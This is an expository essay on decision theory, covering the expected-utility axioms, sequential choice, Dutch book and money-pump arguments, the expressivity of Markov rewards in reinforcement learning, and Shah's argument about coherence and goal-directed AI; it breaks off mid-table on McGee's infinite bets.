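# Formal guarantees for decision procedures that follow no utility function

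## Decision procedures, utility functions and formal guarantees

A decision procedure is any rule that takes an agent's information and options and returns a choice. The best-known rule in decision theory, the field of philosophy and economics that studies such procedures, is to maximise expected utility. An agent following this rule assigns a number to every outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The numbers assigned to outcomes make up the agent's utility function. Theorems give formal guarantees about agents that choose this way. For example, under fairly mild assumptions, no series of bets can lead them into a sure loss, which would leave them worse off by their own preferences however the world turns out, when a better course was available.

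Many procedures, such as a thermostat's or that of a clerk working through a checklist, have no utility function written into them. Some may still have desirable properties that can be proved mathematically. It helps to examine one agent with one choice to make before asking which properties those are.

A traveller can choose between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a ticket that wins her Cardiff with probability 0.8 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. The destinations and the taste for Cardiff come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The ticket is a lottery, an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities. Bangkok is also a lottery, with a single prize. A preference is a comparison between two options, and A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, she is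 indifferent. If only A ≽ B holds, she strictly prefers A. She may also have a preferential gap, where she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, and slightly improving one of them need not make her prefer it.

Whether she should take the ticket depends on how far Bangkok falls short of Cardiff, which her ranking of the three cities doesn't show. We can measure this by varying the ticket's chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok. Suppose this happens at 0.75. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 0.75. The ticket on offer has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so she takes it. A ticket with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff would have expected utility 0.6, so she would choose Bangkok instead.

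The zero and the unit are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and the first ticket is 4.2, and her choice is the same. But the spacing matters. Squaring the original numbers keeps the cities in the same order but lowers Bangkok to 0.5625, so she would now prefer the 0.6 ticket to Bangkok.

Utility is also different from money. Pascal took the rational choice to be the one with the highest expected monetary value. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* recounts that Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli changed the theory because each extra dollar adds a little less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. Some theorists read the probabilities as objective chances and others as the agent's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explicitly states that the formalism works under either reading.

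### The four axioms and what they buy

So far the example has assumed that the traveller ranks lotteries by expected utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead took the agent's preferences as given and identified four conditions, or axioms, that those preferences must satisfy for some utility function to fit them. In the list below, A, B and C are any lotteries, p is a probability, and pA + (1−p)C is the compound lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

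- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every p above 0 and below 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between pA + (1−p)C and B.

The plausibility of completeness depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, and since an agent must choose something, completeness then holds almost automatically. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is then doubtful that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

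*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with a choice between fruits. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana is offered two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Heads wins an apple with the first coin and a banana with the second, and tails wins chocolate with either. Independence requires her to prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the chocolate is common to both.

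Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no probability is small enough to make them worth risking. People who cross a busy road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a very small chance of death for ten dollars, but many object to continuity when the choice is described as a gamble between ten dollars and death.

By the representation theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

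The construction is the one already used for the traveller. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that the agent finds it exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows the gamble to replace the outcome inside larger lotteries. For the traveller, Cardiff is best, Amsterdam is worst, and Bangkok is as good as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam as the alternative. A ticket with an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is therefore as good as a 0.375 chance of Cardiff, and 0.375 is also the ticket's expected utility. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome. Independence also implies that a higher chance is better, while completeness and transitivity ensure that the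 comparisons cover every pair and fit into one order. The argument also needs the technical assumption that the agent treats a compound lottery as equivalent to the simple one with the same overall probabilities.

The theorem establishes only that some function fits the agent's preferences, though people often read more into it. The agent need not have that function anywhere in its head or its code. Nor is the theorem advice to maximise expected utility, since an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so and an agent that violates them has no such function to maximise. The axioms also don't restrict what the agent wants. Its preferences can satisfy them whether it wants to help people or to see as many as possible suffer. The utilities of two agents share no common scale, so two travellers may have identical preferences even if one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other considers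 it only the least bad option.

The result has two further gaps that matter for how people use it. First, the probabilities in its lotteries are given, whereas a mountaineer wondering about the weather has to supply her own. Leonard Savage closed that gap in 1954 with a richer set of axioms that yields both a probability function and a utility function. Second, a representation theorem doesn't show why anyone should obey its axioms. Philosophers defend the axioms with Dutch books (sets of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss) and money pumps (series of trades, each permitted by the agent's preferences, that leave it with less than it could have kept).

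The axioms can also be dropped individually, and much of the mathematics still holds. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and got utilities with several dimensions instead of one.

### What a guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee is a theorem that an agent's behaviour has a stated property in every situation of a stated class, under stated assumptions. For example, a lift's controller might open the doors only when the speed sensor reads zero. The property is that the doors never open while the lift is moving, and the class of situations is every possible sequence of button presses. The assumptions are that the sensor reads correctly and that the doors obey the controller. Under these assumptions, the property is certain to hold, and neither the controller's rule nor the guarantee involves a utility function.

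Each of these parts can be weak while the others are strong. If the sensor sticks at zero, the proof is still valid, but the passengers are in danger. A property can also require so little that proving it is of little use. For example, a lift that never opens its doors satisfies the guarantee.

Guarantees also differ in strength, as the traveller's ticket shows. She can be certain only of a utility of at least 0, because the ticket may send her to Amsterdam. Her expected utility is 0.8, which is higher than Bangkok's 0.75. If she makes the same choice repeatedly, with independent draws, her average utility converges to 0.8, but this can take many holidays. After 100 holidays there is still a chance of roughly 9% that her average is below the 0.75 she could have had every time; after 1,000 holidays the chance is under one in ten thousand. All of this assumes that the printed odds are right.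 If the true chance of Cardiff is 0.7, the ticket is worse than Bangkok both in expectation and in the long run.

So the claim that a procedure "is guaranteed to do well" is incomplete unless the kind of guarantee is specified. A long-run guarantee can be enough for an agent that faces the same kind of choice a million times, but it doesn't help an agent that faces an irreversible choice only once.

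### Choices in sequence

Most of the guarantees that matter concern a series of choices, which decision theorists represent as a decision tree. The tree starts from a first choice and branches at every later choice or chance event, with an outcome at the end of each path. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. He wants to hear them and get home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay. The numbers are invented and represent how he ranks the outcomes before he sets off.

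```
Before the island
 |
 |-- have the crew tie him to the mast --> home, humiliated       (7)
 |
 '-- sail unrestrained
       |
       '-- on hearing the song
             |-- sail on ----------------> home, with dignity    (10)
             '-- stay -------------------> the island for good    (0)
```

A naive chooser re-plans at each step and assumes that every path in the decision tree is open. Naive Ulysses sees an outcome worth 10, so he doesn't use the ropes. When he hears the song, he re-plans and stays, and gets the outcome worth 0.

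Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and planning around them. A sophisticated Ulysses rules out "sail on" because he knows he will not do it. He is left with being tied up, worth 7, or sailing free and giving in, worth 0, so he chooses the ropes. If he gives himself some chance q of resisting, sailing free is worth 10q to him, and he should risk it only when q is above 0.7.

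A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it. A resolute Ulysses plans to sail past the Sirens unrestrained. When he hears their song, he would rather stay, but he sails on because that was his plan, and he gets the 10.

The naive chooser is hard to defend as rational, because he relies on a future self whom he has good reason to distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, plausibly, that the dispute between the sophisticated and resolute choosers may come down to different readings of the decision tree. If Ulysses has the strength to keep to a plan, then "sail on" is an option open to him, and a sophisticated chooser would count on it. If he lacks that strength, he will not carry out the plan, even if we call him resolute.

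If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, stay fixed over time and respond to news in the standard way, all three styles follow the same plan, because the plan that looks best at the outset still looks best when the agent reaches the later choices. The styles diverge when preferences shift, as with Ulysses, or break the axioms. Because the same preferences can pass a test under one style and fail it under another, a theorem about how an agent without a utility function fares in a decision tree is incomplete unless it specifies the style of choice.

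### Three ways of having no utility function

Calling an agent a non-maximiser may mean that no utility function over outcomes fits its choices. Suppose a traveller strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. A fitting function would need u(Cardiff) > u(Bangkok) > u(Amsterdam) > u(Cardiff), which no numbers satisfy. A utility function also can't represent a preferential gap, where the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, because two utilities are either unequal, which means preference, or equal, which means indifference.

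The claim may instead mean that nothing inside the agent computes a utility. For example, a travel agency's program might use a table that lists which destination to book from every pair, without assigning a value to any of them. If the entries happen to be consistent, a utility function still fits the program's behaviour, and an observer who sees only the bookings could not tell the program from one that maximises utility.

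An agent may also compute utilities without maximising them. For example, the program might calculate expected utilities on the traveller's scale and book the first option on the list that reaches 0.7. If the list has Bangkok (0.75) followed by the ticket worth 0.8, the program books Bangkok without evaluating the ticket.

Such a program's choices over these three destinations fit no utility function, not even a coarser one that ties every acceptable option at the top. Cardiff and Bangkok both clear the bar, so the program takes whichever comes first and behaves as if indifferent. By independence, it should then be indifferent between a ticket with a 0.72 chance of Cardiff and one with a 0.72 chance of Bangkok, if both otherwise lead to Amsterdam. But the tickets score 0.72 and 0.54, so only the Cardiff ticket clears the bar, and the program picks it in either order. The choices violate independence,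 so by the representation theorem no utility function over the destinations fits them, even though the program has one internally.

An agent's choices are the evidence for whether a utility function fits its behaviour. Whether anything in the agent computes such a function is a question about its code or brain. The theorems about sure loss concern behaviour, so they mostly don't address that question.

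### Every policy maximises something

Whether any utility function fits a decision procedure depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are defined broadly enough, some utility function always fits.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that someone might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and so violate transitivity without being confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome replies that either the comparison changes how the agent sees the car, in which case the description of the option should include that change, or it changes nothing and transitivity applies. In the first case, "car A when the rival is B" and "car A when the rival is C" become two options, so there is no cycle. But a theorist who may split options like this at will can remove any cycle.

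In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah responds to the argument that, roughly, a very intelligent agent will leave no exploitable inconsistencies in its behaviour, so it will look like a maximiser of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous. He shows that every policy maximises some utility function over histories. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step and would collect less if it did anything else, so the policy maximises U.

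The construction needs a small change if an episode can end early. If the policy leads to shutdown after three steps, an agent that follows it collects 3, but an agent that deviates once to keep running for another ten steps collects more. Setting U to 0 at every step after the first deviation fixes this.

Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Over ten steps, it scores ten out of ten by the measure "twitched when a twitching robot would have twitched". His other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and one that follows a table filled in at random. All three count as maximisers of expected utility, though none looks like an agent with a goal. It is hard to see how anyone could exploit them, because they want nothing that could be taken away.

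The representation theorem does not constrain an agent's observed behaviour in a deterministic world where each situation occurs once. Three of its four axioms matter only for lotteries or for comparisons that the agent never has to make. The fourth, transitivity, is trivially satisfied, because an observer sees the agent end up with one history when it could have had others and can rank that history on top. The theorem does constrain behaviour when outcomes are coarser. If an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, an agent that strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff has no utility function. If an outcome is a whole history, "Cardiff, after having swapped twice" is different from "Cardiff", and the agent may simply like swapping. However, snapshots leave out much that people care about, such as how a result came about, and Shah sees no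 reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would be about snapshots.

Defenders of coherence arguments, which include Dutch books and money pumps, reply that the arguments were meant for agents already assumed to pursue goals in the world, not to show that intelligence implies having goals. They argue that an agent trying to bring about certain results gets less of what it wants if it fails to act like a maximiser of expected utility over those results. On this view the twitching robot is irrelevant, because nobody was worried about it. The reply is sound, and it concedes Shah's logical claim. The argument now has two premises, that the agent cares about results and that caring about results competently means maximising expected utility, and the theorems bear only on the second.

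The premise about caring needs support from elsewhere, which might come from how AI systems are trained and what people want from them. Training that grades an AI system on results will tend to remove behaviour that wastes resources by going in circles, even if that behaviour is optimal under some utility function over histories. People also want machines that get things done. Shah accepts that considerations like these could matter, and treats them as empirical claims about what humans are likely to build. He also expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone has to write down must be fairly simple.

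Simplicity alone cannot supply the missing premise, because some simple machines do not seek goals. It does exclude the random table, since no machine stores a separate random instruction for each history over any realistic length of time. With two possible observations and two actions, there are already 4²⁰, or about a trillion, different histories of twenty steps. But simplicity does not exclude the twitching robot, which is about as simple as a machine can be.

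The phrase "follows no utility function" is meaningful only once someone has specified what the utilities are assigned to. The program with the 0.7 bar has no utility function over destinations, but it has one over complete histories, as does every other decision procedure.

### What a reward function can express

The same problem arises in engineering, in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It learns a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later ones. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising such a sum covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. If the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, the hypothesis is trivially true for any preferences that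 satisfy the four axioms. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward at each step can be the amount by which that step raised the utility of the agent's history so far. Such an agent would need a perfect memory. The interesting case is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state and action.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each of these three types, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but must keep to it.

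A smaller case shows why. A robot passes through two rooms and presses left or right in each, and the task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. Its total reward is one number for what it does in room one plus another for what it does in room two. Write V(LR) for the total from left-then-right, and so on. Then

V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR),

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If LR and RL each scored higher than both LL and RR, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward function makes the two acceptable policies beat the two unacceptable ones. The trouble is that whether a press in room two is good depends on what happened in room one, and a Markov reward cannot see that far back.

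Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting produced some sets that no reward function could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also showed that, in a finite environment, an algorithm based on linear programming can find a reward function that expresses the task, or report that none exists, in polynomial time. This guarantee is for a known environment. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

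Bowling and colleagues then identified exactly what a Markov reward adds to the four axioms. They take preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories, and write t·A for the lottery A with one extra step t placed in front. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, amounts in terms of utility to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two prospects may shrink the difference between them, but it may not reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. For instance, let u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4, r(t) = 3 and γ(t) = 0.5. Then t·A is worth 8 and t·B is worth 5, and the gap has halved from 6 to 3.

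The two-room task fails this axiom. The designer wants the agent to press right in room two if it pressed left in room one, and left if it pressed right. The first press therefore reverses her preference between the two continuations, which no value of γ(t) from 0 to 1 can do. Another example in Abel and colleagues fails for a different reason. The acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals concern what happens, so on their account a designer has no grounds for preferring one policy to the other.

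Adding information to the state often solves this problem. If the robot's state records which button it pressed in room one, a Markov reward can express the two-room task. Here again, the conclusion that no function fits depended on the choice of objects, which the designer can change. A larger state takes more memory and gives the agent more cases to learn about.

Enlarging the state does not fix every failure. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin and then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. Its designer scores each policy by its average total minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom, and adding the coin's result to the state does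 let a Markov reward produce the right behaviour here. But as a preference over lotteries, the designer's objective also violates independence. The designer prefers a sure total of 2 to a sure total of 1. If each is mixed with an even chance of 1, the preference reverses, because the first becomes the gamble that scores 0.5 while the second still scores 1. No enlargement of the state can represent all of these preferences as an expected sum.

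Hard constraints can also break independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest expected profit among plans whose expected safety margin is at least zero. Plan A has profit 1 and margin 0, and plan B has profit 3 and margin −1, so the firm prefers A because B is inadmissible. Plan C has profit 0 and margin 1. If the firm instead chooses between a coin toss over A and C and a coin toss over B and C, the first has expected profit 0.5 and margin 0.5, and the second has expected profit 1.5 and margin 0. Both are admissible, so the firm prefers the mixture with B, whereas independence requires it to prefer the one with A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can break independence, and another to show the same for continuity.

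One response is to let the reward have several dimensions. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional Markov reward. In the two-room task, one reward could count left presses and another right presses, and the acceptable policies would be those that earn at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra expressive power means violating at least one of the axioms. The designer can specify the task she wanted, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no longer applies to the agent.

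## What maximising expected utility guarantees, and what it leaves open

A designer who drops one of the four axioms can no longer use the theorems that depend on it. How much she loses depends on what those theorems establish about an agent that satisfies all four, and on their other assumptions. The oldest of these theorems is about bets.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose someone has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. She regards 60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, and for one that pays 100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who knows her credences but nothing about the weather can sell her both tickets for 120. Exactly one pays out, so she loses 20 whether or not it rains. If both credences had been 0.4, he could have bought the two tickets from her for 80 and collected 100.

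Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem that grew out of their work. Assume an agent's credences fix the prices at which it will buy or sell bets. The credences satisfy the axioms of probability if none is negative, if every tautology has credence 1, and if the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. If the agent violates any of these conditions, there is a set of bets at its prices on which it will lose money whatever happens.

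The converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, guarantees that if an agent's credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses whatever happens. By the agent's credences, each bet at its price has an expected value of zero. Expected values add up, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected value of zero, whereas a set that lost in every case would have a negative one. This covers an expected-utility maximiser only if the bets pay in utility rather than money.

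The Dutch book theorem is a weaker argument than it looks for the claim that everyone ought to have such credences. The woman with the two tickets could decline to bet, or consider both offers together and see that they cost 120 and return 100. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that someone who cares about the net result of all her transactions has no obvious reason to accept each one separately. A careless bookmaker might even take the wrong side of the bets and give her a sure gain. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, her evaluations would be defective even if she never met a bookmaker, because she considers each ticket fair although the pair cannot be. None of this weakens the converse theorem, which protects an agent with such credences from a sure loss even if it accepts every bet it considers fair. The next section considers whether an agent needs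 a utility function to have this protection.

### Changing credences without loss

An agent also has to revise its credences as it learns. The standard rule is to conditionalise. On learning E, the agent's new credence in a claim A should be its old credence in A given E, which is its credence in A and E together divided by its credence in E. David Lewis devised an argument that planning to do anything else exposes the agent to a sure loss.

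Suppose the woman now has coherent credences. Her credence that her barometer will fall overnight is 0.5. Her credence in rain is 0.8 given that it falls and 0.3 given that it doesn't, so her overall credence in rain is 0.55. But she plans to adopt a credence of only 0.6 in rain if the barometer falls. In the evening, the bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair.

| Ticket pays | if | Price |
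|---|---|---|
| 100 | the barometer falls and it rains | 40 |
| 80 | the barometer does not fall | 40 |
| 20 | the barometer falls | 10 |

She has paid 90. If the barometer doesn't fall, she collects 80 and has lost 10. If it falls, she collects 20, and the first ticket has become a plain bet on rain. She now values that bet at 60, so the bookmaker buys it back for 60, and she has again lost 10.

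Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that an agent that plans to conditionalise is safe from any such strategy. Both results concern plans. If the woman had no plan and woke up with a credence of 0.6, the bookmaker could not have known in the evening which tickets to sell. For this reason, *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) formulates conditionalising as a rule about the updating plan an agent has before the evidence arrives.

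The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will turn out true. Dmitri Gallow showed that if they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even an agent that conditionalises. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and a host will open an empty door, either 1 or 3. Whether the agent conditionalises on "the prize is not behind door 1" or on "the prize is not behind door 3", its credence in door 2 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2. It will therefore sell a ticket today for 20 that pays 60 if the prize is behind door 2, and buy it back tomorrow for 30. The agent can avoid this by conditionalising on which door the host opened, since he opens only one.

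*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) shows that, when the number of possible states is finite, an agent escapes exploitation if and only if its present credences are a weighted average of the credences it may come to have. The woman's planned credences in rain are 0.6 and 0.3, with equal probability, so they average 0.45. Her present credence is 0.55, so she values a rain ticket at 55 tonight but expects, on average, to value it at 45 in the morning. The condition applies to the agent's credences in all events together, so meeting it for rain alone would not be enough.

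### Keeping to a plan

A maximiser of expected utility keeps to its original plan in any finite decision tree, as long as it conditionalises and its utilities stay fixed. This property is called dynamic consistency. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) defines it as the requirement that, at every point in the tree, the part of the original best plan from that point onwards is exactly what is best there.

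An example from *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) shows how an agent that maximises expected utility keeps to its plan. With probability 0.5, the agent will get to choose between a utility of 1 for certain and a 0.6 chance of 2. Otherwise it gets a 0.4 chance of 3 and has nothing to decide. Before the chance event, the plan to gamble is worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the plan to take the certain 1 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1. If the agent reaches the choice, gambling is worth 1.2 and the certain option 1, so it gambles as planned. The other branch had added the same 0.6 to both plans, so dropping it doesn't change which is better.

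In general, a plan's expected utility is

P(E₁) × (expected utility of the plan given E₁) + P(E₂) × (expected utility of the plan given E₂) + …,

where E₁, E₂ and so on are the things the agent may learn before its next choice. Each term depends on a different part of the plan, so the best plan overall consists of the best continuation after each piece of evidence. Applying the same reasoning from the last choices back to the first covers a tree of any finite depth. A continuation with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so the original plan may include a foolish choice there. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) accordingly limits the requirement to later points that the agent reaches with positive probability.

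An agent that maximises expected utility can still abandon its plans, as Ulysses did, if it updates its probabilities badly. The expected utility of a plan is calculated with probabilities conditional on the evidence, and the agent will agree with its earlier plan only if it uses those same probabilities once it has the evidence. *Conservative Updating* (2021) cites Paolo Ghirardato's result that, for agents that maximise expected utility at each point, conditionalising is equivalent to dynamic consistency together with consequentialism, the condition that the agent disregards what would have happened if the evidence had been different.

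### Why free information does not hurt

Suppose the woman is choosing between a picnic and a museum. The picnic is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and the museum is worth 5 in any weather. She can choose tonight, or look at the barometer in the morning and then choose. This time she plans to conditionalise. The table gives the expected utility of each option after each reading.

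| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Museum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Better of the two | 5 | 7 | 6 |

If she chooses tonight, she has to pick one row, and the museum has the higher average, 5. If she waits, she can take the better option in each column, which averages 6. Looking at the barometer is therefore worth 1 to her. It could never be worth less than 0, because the best entry in each column is at least as high as the entry in any fixed row. It would be worth exactly 0 if the museum were worth 8, since she would then go there whatever the reading.

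I. J. Good published the general theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Ramsey. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for an agent that acts over many steps. If the agent bases its next action on additional observations, the expected value of its best action cannot fall.

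According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), the classical reason for the result is that an agent free to ignore what it learns can always do what it would have done anyway. But such an agent may still respond badly to the information. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms therefore makes explicit that the agent must be certain that it will conditionalise and then choose the best option. His counterexamples are a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act.

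Gathering information must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says it is certainly dry, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Knowledge can also spoil an outcome. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who has good reason not to learn who the murderer is before choosing.

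In another case from the same essay, an agent can look out of the window at the weather for free. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that the agent would look, and $2 in a white box if she foresaw that it would not. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely, and it judges its acts only by what they cause. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which was worth 50 cents by its original credences. So it prefers not to look. The weather has no bearing on the boxes, but the act of looking is itself evidence about what they contain, and Good's proof does not allow for this.

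The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which values an act by what the act is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would take both. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box. Yet, as Skyrms explains, it would refuse a free look inside, because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. The theorem can also fail in games. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can lower expected utility when an agent's actions alter the probabilities of the states it is betting on.

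### By the agent's own standards and by ours

All these guarantees are relative to an agent's own credences and utilities. If their assumptions hold, nobody can make the agent lose by its own standards, but it may still do very badly by ours.

Suppose a spiteful tour guide chooses between the picnic and the museum, and he wants the tourists to get soaked. A picnic in the rain is worth 10 to him, a dry picnic 0, and the museum 5. If he chooses tonight, he picks the picnic, for an expected utility of 5.5. If he checks the barometer first, he picks the picnic when it falls, for an expected utility of 8, and the museum when it doesn't, for 5, which averages 6.5. The barometer is worth 1 to him, as it was to the woman who wanted a nice day. He also keeps to his plans, and no bookmaker can trap him into a sure loss. His coherence helps him get the tourists soaked, so they would be better off if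 he were less coherent.

Theorems about artificial agents have the same gap. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that must accept or reject contracts, each of which assigns a reward to every possible event. They prove that if the agent's decisions are complete and consistent in certain ways, and it never accepts a contract that loses in every event, then it acts as if it assigned probabilities to events and accepted contracts with positive expected reward. One of their examples is a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust and penalised for falling down the stairs. The theorem takes the rewards as given, so a robot rewarded for spreading dust could also satisfy every axiom.

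Coherence doesn't make beliefs accurate either. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that a fair coin will land heads, and before each toss it pays 80 for a ticket that pays 100 on heads. It loses 30 per toss on average, and after 1,000 independent tosses it is almost certain to have lost a lot. But the loss isn't sure, because the coin could land heads every time. Conditionalising on the results will correct the agent only if it started with some credence that the coin is fair, since no evidence can raise a credence of zero.

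Even if an agent's credences are accurate, maximising expected utility can make ruin likely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, describes an investor who can repeatedly put all her money into start-ups that each have a 20% chance of returning it tenfold and otherwise lose it. If her utility is proportional to her money, she should invest everything each time, because each round doubles her expected wealth. After ten rounds her expected wealth is 1,024 times her starting wealth, but the chance that she has any money left is about one in ten million. Her choices are coherent throughout, and she would make them again. Most of us would want her to have a different utility function, but the theorems give no grounds for choosing one.

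### The cost of computing

The axioms of probability also require more than any real reasoner can do. They require credence 1 in every tautology, however long. To be safe from bookmakers who know more logic, an agent must also have credence 1 in every other logical truth, and no general procedure can decide whether a given sentence is one. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a theorem they have not proved can lose for certain to a bookmaker who has found the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless describes 0.5 as more reasonable than full confidence for someone who has no idea whether the claim is true.

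Even recognising a Dutch book can be hard. A reader's comment on the forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives a short argument for this. Suppose there are n claims of the form "p and not q and r", and a bet on each costs 1 and pays n + 1 if the claim is true. Buying every bet costs n, so the buyer is certain to profit exactly when at least one of the claims must be true. Checking this is a standard hard problem in computer science, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Planning also takes a lot of computation, since a decision tree with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ paths.

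Any actual system will therefore approximate, and the theorems above don't cover approximations. A system that conditionalises roughly and searches only part of the tree may come close to the guarantees or fall far short of them. We would need a separate theorem for reasoners with limited computation, or an experiment, to find out which.

### Infinite sequences and unbounded utilities

The last gap would remain even with unlimited computing power. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes Vann McGee's set of bets on a coin tossed until it lands tails. Money stands for utility.

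| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 |

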